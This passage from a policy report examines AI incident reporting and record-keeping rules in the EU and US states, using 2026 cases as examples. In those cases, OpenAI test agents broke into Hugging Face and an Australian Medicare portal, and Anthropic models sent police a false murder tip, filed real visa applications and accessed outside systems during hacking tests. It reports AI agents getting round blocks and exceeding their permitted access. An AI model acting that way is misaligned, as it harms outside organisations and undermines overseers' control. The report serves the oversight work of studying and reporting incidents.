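Soon after the disclosure, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) listed questions the public still needed answered, including how OpenAI had detected the breach, whether it had seen similar behaviour before, how secure the test environment was and how quickly the company had warned those affected. OpenAI's August report covers all four of these questions. Wijk and colleagues answered others, such as what instructions the agents had received.

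The human decisions remain much less clear than the agents' actions. Wijk and colleagues agreed not to examine the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its plans to fix the problems. The agreed period, 26 June to 13 July, left out the activity in May and the alert of 19 July. OpenAI chose which data to share, although it supplied more on request, and it could remove non-public information from the published findings. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out and have not confirmed its claims.

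Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, in September that what OpenAI knew and when was still an open question. An outsider would need the records of the 27 June advice and the 7 July restart to answer it, including who made each decision and what evidence they had at the time. Under the scheme in the previous section, these would be decision records linked to the alerts. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents during training and evaluation.

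### Who was told about the breach

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. On 6 July OpenAI had told the maker of the package store about a flaw that the agents had exploited, so that the maker could fix it. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its models' role on 20 July and the public a day later.

OpenAI also notified authorities in the European Union, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI. California received no mandatory report. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for one under SB 53, Mission Local reported. The state's attorney general has nevertheless opened an investigation. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records,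 with little success.

Authorities on two continents could therefore start with very different information about the same event. The EU received a notice, but its rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Most of what other developers could learn came from publications that OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to issue.

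### Incidents that took months to find

On 18 June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines for an internal evaluation. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way round. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). The portal holds aggregate statistics rather than patients' medical histories, and the government said it had found no sign of a wider compromise.

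OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing its models' past activity for misbehaviour. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, in a notice sent to a public mailbox for reports of security flaws. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts".

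Services Australia then informed the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity, on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard the following weekend, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that officials' emails and texts show delays within the government as well. The portal had repeatedly rejected the agent's requests, so its own systems could have given the first warning. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that a government investigation is examining why they didn't.

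Anthropic's best-known case, which involved no break-in, happened at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, when its Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder through a public web form. The model wrote as if it were a possible witness. It was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

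Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and halted the testing process, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The company told the police on 7 October. A spam filter had kept the tip from reaching homicide investigators. After meeting the company, the police found the submission in the website's records and the matching email still in the spam folder, according to Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia*. These records independently confirmed Anthropic's account, but the police had no reason to look for them until the company made contact.

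The Anthropic model that filed the 20 visa applications mentioned earlier was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real one. Hoefer dates the applications to May and August and notes that Anthropic itself reported them to the government. He gives no date for their discovery. Anthropic made the episode public in October, at least 123 days after the May applications.

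Shortly afterwards the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put a senior defence official in charge of designing a disclosure process.

Anthropic had already found three more serious incidents by reviewing its evaluation transcripts. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, explains that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked whether anyone had noticed unusual traffic before 23 July, whether anyone had collected network logs of the test environments, and who was responsible for reviewing them. The question about traffic had been raised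 in an earlier letter, but Anthropic had not addressed it in its reply.

Google and Meta have disclosed incidents in which their agents accessed outside systems, according to Jose and Thomas, who give no dates for them. Google's delays therefore can't be compared with the others here.

### How long each step took

Three of the cases have dates for when the event happened, when the developer discovered it and when the affected organisation was notified. For Hugging Face, the period in the table runs from 11 July, when its internal data was first disclosed, to the day OpenAI linked its agents to the breach.

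| Incident | Event | Developer found it | Affected organisation told | Days to find | Days to tell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 54 | 30 | 84 |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 | 9 | 81 |

Hugging Face is the quickest case partly because the victim detected the attack and announced it. In the other two, the affected organisation learned what had happened from the developer. The Hugging Face total would also be much longer if counted from the first signs of trouble, because OpenAI made the connection 55 days after an internal team noticed the message board and 23 days after the alert of 27 June.

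These delays are close to common limits on how long companies keep logs. Under a 30-day limit, OpenAI's record of the Medicare agent would have been deleted 24 days before anyone looked for it, and Anthropic's record of the Philadelphia tip 42 days before. A 90-day limit would have preserved both, but the Australian Signals Directorate heard about the Medicare breach on day 89 and would have had one day to ask for the portal's logs. The earliest file in the Hugging Face case was 91 days old when the two companies compared evidence.

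Gomez and colleagues suggest keeping flagged sessions for 90 days. Nobody had flagged the Medicare or Philadelphia sessions, so under that policy they could have expired much sooner. US federal agencies must keep six months of searchable logs, which would have covered every dated event here.

Routine deletion is not known to have destroyed crucial evidence in any of these incidents. This is weak reassurance, because the developers found the Medicare, Philadelphia and hacking-test incidents by searching old records. If the logs of a similar incident had already been deleted, the incident would probably never have become public.

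### GovAI's seven recommendations

Kara's brief argues that current reporting rules do not reliably bring such incidents to light, since the public learned about them from the companies, their victims, independent researchers and government evaluators. It makes seven recommendations to policymakers in the US states and the EU:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
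3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation is essential for these cases because all the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents above happened during training or testing. The first recommendation might have produced a warning before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders found the break-in to the package store on 5 July, when it had apparently harmed nobody outside the company. A report would have been due on 8 July with New York's 72-hour deadline, three days before the agents reached Hugging Face's internal data, or on 20 July with California's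 15-day deadline, a week after the attack ended. Even the earlier report would have helped only if someone had read it quickly and questioned the decision to resume testing.

If test agents had been required to identify themselves on web forms, the Philadelphia police could have traced the tip to Anthropic in July. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's accounts and computers, so a label that depended on their cooperation would probably have failed. In such cases, developers would need records that let them check whether suspicious traffic had come from their own systems.

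The fifth recommendation is most directly relevant to a single audit trail. The US agencies' October guidance already lists evidence to preserve, but it is voluntary. The Hugging Face investigation suggests that a binding rule should explicitly require a recorded time for every action, since the investigators had to estimate the times afterwards. The rule should also explicitly cover shared services such as the package store, where the agents left most of their messages. When OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July, the new copy started empty. The company says it kept the old store's storage, but a less careful clean-up could have destroyed the earlier messages.

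Resetting the test environment should not erase recent activity either. A rule that covered only technical logs would still leave out the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, so developers should also have to keep security alerts, the names of the people who assessed them and the reasons for letting a test continue.

The cost of keeping every trajectory for years is a serious objection to such a rule. The ExploitGym experiments launched at least tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days, and most of the trajectories would be of no interest to anyone. A rule could instead require developers to keep all records for a few months, then only those connected with an incident. That initial period would have to be longer than the 72 days Anthropic took to notice the Philadelphia tip.

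### Where a linked record would have helped

The strongest argument for linking records comes from the period before the attack on Hugging Face. The observations of 26 May, the alert of 27 June and the crash in early July all concerned agents misusing the package store. If they had shared an incident number, whoever approved the restart on 7 July could have seen that the crash was part of a pattern. But the responders on 27 June already knew about the message board, and the on-call staff still advised against stopping the evaluation. A link would have shown that information to more people, but they might still not have acted on it.

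OpenAI's remedy combines better records with firmer rules. It is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its safety incident plan, bringing safety, security and alignment staff into one response, and specifying who may pause a test. If these staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI also believes that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own estimate, but it suggests a monitoring failure that an index of records would not have fixed.

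A record shared between Hugging Face and OpenAI could have saved only a few days. Hugging Face published its statement on 16 July, and OpenAI matched the evidence four days later. For most of those four days, OpenAI did not know it had anything to compare.

The long delays in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases happened mainly because nobody had looked for the incidents, and an index cannot link incidents that nobody has noticed. But a good index could have made the search faster once it began. Anthropic's July review covered cybersecurity evaluations, while the false tip came from a different kind of test, and the company found it 60 days after publishing the review's results. If every test had a deployment record showing whether the agent could reach the internet, reviewers could have listed every test with internet access at the start. With such records, OpenAI might also have found the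 Medicare breach sooner than 22 days after it connected its agents with Hugging Face.

OpenAI then failed to notify Services Australia for 30 days. Linked logs might have shortened its checks, but it could have sent a provisional warning without them. It had contacted Hugging Face on the day it found that company's credentials, before it was sure what had happened. An emergency contact list would also have helped, since the notice took another five days to get from a public mailbox to the Australian Signals Directorate.

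## The European Union: records compiled on request and a single reporting portal

The European authorities that OpenAI notified of the Hugging Face breach apply detailed rules on what a frontier developer must record. Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. Systemic risk means roughly a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). A developer can show compliance with the Act by signing and following the code.

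The chapter lets developers leave some of their most important evidence scattered until an official asks for it. A separate EU proposal would have given companies a single portal for reporting cyber and data incidents, but it did not cover reporting under the AI Act. National governments now want to replace the portal with one in each country.

### The incident record

Measure 9.2 of the code lists nine items that a developer must track, document and report, to the best of its knowledge:

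1. the start and end dates of the incident, or the best estimates
2. the harm, and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to the incident
4. the model involved
5. a description of the available material on the model's role
6. what the developer has done or plans to do in response
7. what it recommends that the authorities do
8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented
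9. patterns found while monitoring the model after release, such as data on near misses, that could be connected with the incident

Several of these items could serve as links in an audit trail. The fourth identifies the model, which under the code's glossary means the relevant version. The fifth resembles an index entry, since officials learn from it what evidence exists but don't receive the evidence itself. But no item identifies the risk register entry or the decision to release the model. In the hypothetical investigation described earlier, a report on INC-52 would have to explain that the list of permitted websites had failed, but officials might still have to ask who approved the deployment and which test that person relied on.

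If a developer doesn't yet have some of this information, it must record the gap in its report. Under Measure 9.1, it must also look for incidents beyond its own logs by reviewing police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and by making it easy for users and other companies to report problems.

The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
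|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Under Measure 9.3, the reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, so the developer can't wait for proof. This would rule out a delay like the 30 days OpenAI spent checking facts before it told Services Australia about the Medicare breach. It would not affect the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the breach, because the reporting period would not yet have started.

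The initial report covers only the first seven items. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and a final report with all nine items within 60 days of resolving it. If a developer learns on 1 March that its model was involved in a serious cyberattack, the initial report is due by 6 March. If the developer files it that day, the first update is due by 3 April. If the developer resolves the incident on 10 May, the final report is due by 9 July. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, might therefore wait four months for a finished root cause analysis.

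Under the code's incident rules, developers report near misses to the AI Office only as background to a serious incident. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a near miss can also oblige a developer to reassess its safety framework, but that duty is separate from reporting. For example, if the break-in to OpenAI's package store, discovered on 5 July, counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI's five-day reporting deadline would have been 10 July, the day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but if it counted as a near miss, OpenAI would have owed no report at that point.

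Measure 9.4 requires developers to keep incident documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. That period is far longer than any of the delays in the 2026 cases. However, the requirement covers only information that the developer gathered for its incident duties, so it would not have applied to the Medicare and Philadelphia logs before anyone noticed those incidents.

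### Evidence that need not be in one place

Developers must send some records to the AI Office without a request. According to the Future of Life Institute, they must send their full safety framework within five business days of approving it and submit a report on each model before release. The institute's online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter* shows that each framework update needs a date, a version number and a changelog, so officials can see which rules applied on a given day. Developers publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive material.

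Measure 10.1 covers the records that stay with the developer until the AI Office asks for them:

| Record | Minimum retention | May the developer compile it on request? |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed description of the model's architecture | 10 years after release | No |
| How the model fits into AI systems, as far as the developer knows | 10 years after release | No |
| Model evaluations, with results and strategies | 10 years after release | No |
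| Safety mitigations | 10 years after release | No |
| Processes, measures and key decisions in assessing and reducing risk | Not stated | Yes |
| Reasons for choosing a particular practice | Not stated | Yes |

The developer must write up the first four records in advance and keep them up to date. It only has to "keep track" of the information on decisions and reasons. Under the official text, developers "need not collect the information of the third paragraph in one medium or place" and may instead compile it when the AI Office requests it. That paragraph covers decisions and reasons, so the exemption does not extend to the model documentation.

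It is less clear which records the ten-year rule covers. The rule applies to "documentation", and its position before the paragraph on decisions suggests that it may cover only the first four records. The Future of Life Institute's summary treats it as covering safety and risk management records generally. A cautious developer would keep its decision records for ten years as well. The ten years run from the day the model goes on the market, so the rule gives no starting date for a model that the company only tests or uses internally.

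There are good reasons not to require a central file. Copying every relevant email, set of minutes and test plan into one system would be expensive, and the AI Office might never ask for most of it. A single break-in could also expose the company's reasoning about its weakest safeguards. Compiling records on request lets the developer answer a narrow question with only the relevant material. Developers also change their methods often, so a fixed filing system might soon stop matching how they work.

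The main drawback of compiling on request is that gaps may stay hidden until someone asks for the records. An incomplete incident report has to identify what is missing, but no similar requirement covers a decision that nobody wrote down. The chapter's recitals state that information about the events leading to an incident is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten before the developer learns of the incident, so developers must track relevant information beforehand. The same reasoning applies to decisions, since the messages in which staff discuss a restart can expire just as logs do.

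Suppose the AI Office had asked OpenAI in December 2026 why on-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, and who approved its restart on 7 July. If each decision had a dated entry with a name and reasons, the company could answer in a day. If the reasons existed only in chat messages, staff would have to reconstruct them after learning the outcome. They might sincerely remember more doubts, or better reasons, than they had at the time. An official reading the file couldn't easily tell which parts had been reconstructed in December.

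The clause allows a developer to keep its records in different places, but the developer must still record and keep track of its decisions. A federated record with a small index would therefore satisfy the code, though the code doesn't explicitly require an index. If it did, the AI Office could ask for the index first to see which files it needed.

### Who signed, and what the AI Office can demand

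The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the other signatories, such as the software company ServiceNow, may never need that chapter because it applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that the systemic-risk rules would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

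Meta declined to sign the code of practice, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Chinese developer DeepSeek is not on the list of signatories either. A company that doesn't sign is still subject to the AI Act but has to show compliance in some other way. It has not promised to record the code's nine items or meet its deadlines, so officials comparing incidents across developers may receive different information from each.

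Signatories can expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi. The European Commission says in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* that enforcement against them will focus on whether they follow the code. The clause on scattered evidence therefore matters in practice, because a signatory that compiles its decision records only when asked is doing what the code allows.

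The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. The attack on Hugging Face had ended 20 days earlier, so the Commission could not have used these powers to get OpenAI's records during the attack. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules.

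A power to request records is only useful if officials know what to request and can understand the answer. In a July 2025 statement published with the chapter, its lead drafters urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also found that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier, because staff were always working to urgent deadlines. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. The team may have grown since, but the more companies the AI Office supervises, the more it will depend on developers having indexed their records before it asks.

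### Secrecy duties

Article 78 of the AI Act applies to anything developers send the AI Office under the code. The article, as reproduced by Future of Life Institute, requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect confidential business information, trade secrets and source code. The European Commission's *Recital 167* adds that they should also protect national security and the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings.

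Authorities must also secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for, according to SpringLex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*. This duty lowers the risk of a leak but makes the AI Office a poor long-term custodian of a single audit trail. If officials collect decision records for one inquiry and then delete them, a later investigator has to go back to the developer. The developer's own retention period therefore matters even after a regulator has had a copy.

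Article 78 allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU when necessary, but only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. An American regulator investigating the same incident could not assume it would see the European file.

A critique on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the article appears to balance secrecy against enforcement but creates a structural imbalance in practice. It proposes giving regulators confidential, enforceable access. Records can be withheld from the public and still be available to the AI Office, and the Commission's new powers should help maintain that distinction. But the public will have trouble judging whether the AI Office uses those powers well, because much of the evidence will be confidential.

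The chapter's recitals state that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, compares this with EU practice on data breaches, where a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, but cautions that the principle may not hold. This protection is weaker than a safe harbour because it does not stop an authority from using the reported facts against the company.

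### The proposal for one portal

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital laws. One of them would create a single entry point for incident reports, following the principle "report once, share many". The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would run it. Slides from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate legislation, list five laws whose reports would have to go through the portal:

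| Law | Typical report |
|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | A significant cyber incident at an organisation that provides essential or important services |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A breach of personal data |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | A major IT incident at a bank or other financial firm |
| Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive | A serious disruption of an essential service, such as electricity supply |
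| eIDAS Regulation | A security breach at a provider of electronic identity or signature services |

The AI Act is not among the laws the proposed portal would cover. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, asked for the Act to be added. A frontier developer would therefore still send its AI incident reports separately to the AI Office. It would use the portal only when the same event also had to be reported under one of the covered laws, for instance because it exposed personal data.

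It is less clear whether the portal would serve the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital components. The law firm Alston & Bird includes the act among the laws served, but the Council's slides do not, and DIGITALEUROPE asked for it to be added. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* explains that ENISA would in any case build the portal on the act's reporting platform.

### One report through the portal

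Suppose the customer file in INC-52 belonged to a European bank and contained account details. The bank might have to report the leak to its data protection authority under the GDPR and to its financial supervisor under DORA. Under the Commission's proposal, the report would take this route:

1. The bank completes a common form on ENISA's portal, or its own software sends the information in a machine-readable format.
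2. ENISA makes an initial check of the form. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which follows a report under NIS2, describes the agency as a technical service provider, so it would not decide whether the bank had broken the law.
3. The portal forwards the report to the authorities entitled to receive it.
4. When the bank learns more, it retrieves its earlier filing and adds to it.
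5. Each authority handles the case under its own law.

If the portal failed, the bank would need another way to meet its deadline. For NIS2, Kennedys finds that the proposal would not change what triggers a report, what the report must contain or when it is due. The proposal would mainly save a company from entering the same facts on several websites. Its lawyers would still have to work out which laws applied.

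According to the Council's slides, reporting is expected to fall by up to 80%. A company that filed one report instead of five would achieve that cut, but few incidents are likely to involve all five laws. The bank would file one report instead of two, a 50% cut. Its work would fall by less than half, because establishing the facts takes much longer than submitting a form.

The AI developer might also have to send the AI Office a report if the leak counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. That report would contain the model version, the inputs and the safeguard that failed, while the bank's would contain the number of customers affected and the steps it had taken to protect them. Both reports would describe the upload of 9 September, but different companies would file them through different channels. Unless someone gave the reports a shared reference number, officials would have to notice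 the match themselves, much as OpenAI and Hugging Face did with the stolen credentials.

The AI Act also divides incident reports between authorities. Developers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities under Article 73. The Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has a field for a reference number assigned by the receiving authority. If a recruitment company built its system on a frontier model and the model caused harm, the recruitment company might report to a national authority and the model's developer to the AI Office. A reference number would connect their files only if both authorities used it.

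### Objections from governments and industry

Many governments supported simpler reporting but opposed an EU-level portal. The Netherlands, Italy, Germany, Spain, Sweden and France backed a paper that called the single entry point an inadequate answer to the differences between reporting rules, according to comments in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026). These countries preferred to harmonise the rules and give companies an information point. Their reasoning is sound up to a point, since a common portal leaves much of the complexity in place when reports have different triggers and deadlines.

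Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reported that several governments also objected to the system's complexity and the risks to information systems and national security. The portal would receive early reports of attacks on banks, hospitals and power companies, perhaps before anyone had fixed the weakness. The Dutch government also objected that the portal would move incident handling to EU level, even though some reports concern national security. According to Kennedys, ENISA would only check and forward the reports, so the Dutch objection is partly about who would hold sensitive information rather than who would respond to an attack.

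Technical feasibility seems to have been less of an obstacle. The Commission and ENISA held workshops in November 2025 and February 2026, the second with more than 150 participants from member states. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) records the conclusion that the portal could accommodate different legal requirements and national arrangements. The security objection remains, because a portal that works as designed can still be an attractive target.

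Industry wanted to go further than the Commission. DIGITALEUROPE called for the portal to cover the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, and for one reporting template and better-aligned deadlines, because current deadlines force companies to file updates too early. Both industry and the governments saw that a portal alone would not fix inconsistent rules, but the governments wanted reform instead of the EU portal, while industry wanted both.

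CENTR, the association of Europe's national internet domain registries, argued for national portals. It noted that NIS2's non-binding recitals already encourage them but that only a few countries have created one. During the negotiations, it also complained that some governments were weakening their commitment by replacing portals that receive reports with points that only provide information.

### The Council's position and the negotiations

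Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, had planned to seek agreement on a negotiating position on 26 June but failed to reach a compromise, according to the Dutch government's *Voortgang onderhandelingen Omnibus Digitaal* (2026). National ambassadors agreed on a position on 21 October, under the Irish presidency that followed.

Their text drops the EU-level portal. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that each member state would instead have a national entry point, supported by an EU information point and provisions for more harmonised and cross-border reporting. CENTR had feared that governments would settle for information points alone, but the national entry points would take reports under different EU laws.

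An earlier draft from member states, circulated by the Council of the EU, shows what the information point might look like. ENISA would run a public website listing the reporting duties in each country and at EU level, with links to the right authority. People could browse it anonymously. The site would help companies find where to report, but it would not hold the reports, so nobody could search it for patterns across countries.

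The Council also wants companies to notify the authorities only of data breaches likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Companies would have up to 96 hours to do so, instead of the GDPR's current 72. Fewer reports would mean less work for companies and officials, but officials would no longer receive reports of small breaches that might form a pattern, such as several leaks through the same AI agent. A company that wanted to find such patterns would have to keep its own record of the breaches it did not report.

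None of this is law yet. Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only after Parliament adopts its own position, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. In June, Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft that included cybersecurity measures, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The EU institutions aim to finish all their simplification packages by the end of 2027, according to Eunews' *EU Council makes progress on the environmental omnibus packages* (2026). On 29 June 2026, the EU separately adopted the part of the package that amends the AI Act.

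The Council's change affects frontier developers less than it affects banks or hospitals, because the AI Office already receives incident reports about the most advanced models from across the EU, with copies to national authorities where required. If the Council's version becomes law, reporting on frontier models will be more centralised than reporting on ordinary cyberattacks.

### One portal is not one record

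A reporting portal collects what companies tell the authorities, while an audit trail also holds evidence that a company may never send to anyone. The EU could have either without the other. A developer with scattered, incomplete records could still file on time through a single portal. Without a single portal, a developer with a good audit trail could use it to prepare 27 different national filings.

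In the bank's case, the portal would show that a supplier's AI agent had published customer data on 9 September. The developer's change history would show that an engineer had changed the list of permitted websites after the release decision, but officials would learn this only if the developer included it in its root cause analysis or handed over the file.

Filings are still useful evidence of what a company told the authorities on each date. The Commission's portal would have let companies retrieve their past reports, although they can also keep their own copies.

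With little effort, the EU could have each filing include the developer's own incident number. Officials could then match a bank's report with the AI Office's file without seeing the underlying logs. This would work with one European portal or 27 national ones, as long as they all used the same field. The harmonised templates that industry and the Council both support would be a natural place to add it.

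## California, New York, Illinois and Washington: separate reports on the same events

A frontier developer will soon have to report the same serious incident to authorities in several US states, whereas in the EU it reports to one body, the AI Office. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will start collecting their own reports in January 2027. The White House is also designing a federal reporting channel. The state laws share long identical passages but differ on who receives a report, how quickly it must arrive and who may read it.

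### The three laws

California's governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act later that year, then rewrote it before it took effect. The final version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), became law on 27 March, according to the bill-tracking service LegiPlex (2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July.

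| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the safety framework duty from January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same |
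| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency agrees to |
| Retention of text removed from published documents | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| First annual report on incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
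| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Older summaries of the New York law can mislead. The original bill covered only models that had cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), but the enacted text has no cost test. New York uses the same computing, revenue and casualty thresholds as California and Illinois. The casualty threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in a single incident.

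New York's law applies only to models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. SB 53 has no such limit, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), but this makes little practical difference for a model that anyone can use online. The register of large developers that New York and Illinois will keep is a more useful addition. In New York, each company must name three contacts for official enquiries, so an investigator will know whom to call. The law doesn't create a matching list of contacts for developers that need to warn a victim quickly, as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach.

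### What counts as a reportable incident

All three states require reports only of a "critical safety incident", and they define it identically. It is any of the following:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
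4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

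CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says California's reporting bar is high because it requires deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe. That leaves out the fourth kind of incident, which can be reportable even if nobody is hurt. But a developer could use each of the conditions for that kind of incident to argue against reporting. An agent that openly ignores a rule has not deceived anyone. If it tampers with a monitor during a safety test, the company may be able to say that the test was meant to provoke this. The company must also judge whether a harmless event has made a catastrophe materially more likely, which is hard even for a company that wants to be honest.

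California judged the attack on Hugging Face to be below this threshold, and the invented INC-52 would be too. Both fit the US agencies' definition of a control incident. A developer's own records should therefore include many incidents that the developer never has to report to a state.

### What the states receive

The reporting form in each state must have four fields: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The states don't require a field for the model version or the developer's own incident number. The EU code lists nine items to report, including the model, a root cause analysis and connected near misses.

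The states could still ask for more, because their laws set only a minimum for the form. New York's office can also write rules requiring further information after an incident, so it could request a root cause analysis or an incident number without waiting for the legislature. For anyone trying to join records together, this power may turn out to be more important than the act's 72-hour deadline, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law-firm summary by Pozza, Scott and White, describes as a marked departure from California's law.

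The summaries of risk from internal use could reveal a danger before an incident occurs, but a company must provide one only if it has assessed that risk. The laws do not require a summary to cite earlier incident reports. If a company rated a risk as low in March and reported an incident involving that risk in April, an official would have to notice the connection.

A developer may redact the published versions of its safety framework or a model's transparency report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The clause does not itself give officials a right to read that information. In Illinois, outside auditors will have access to it from 2028.

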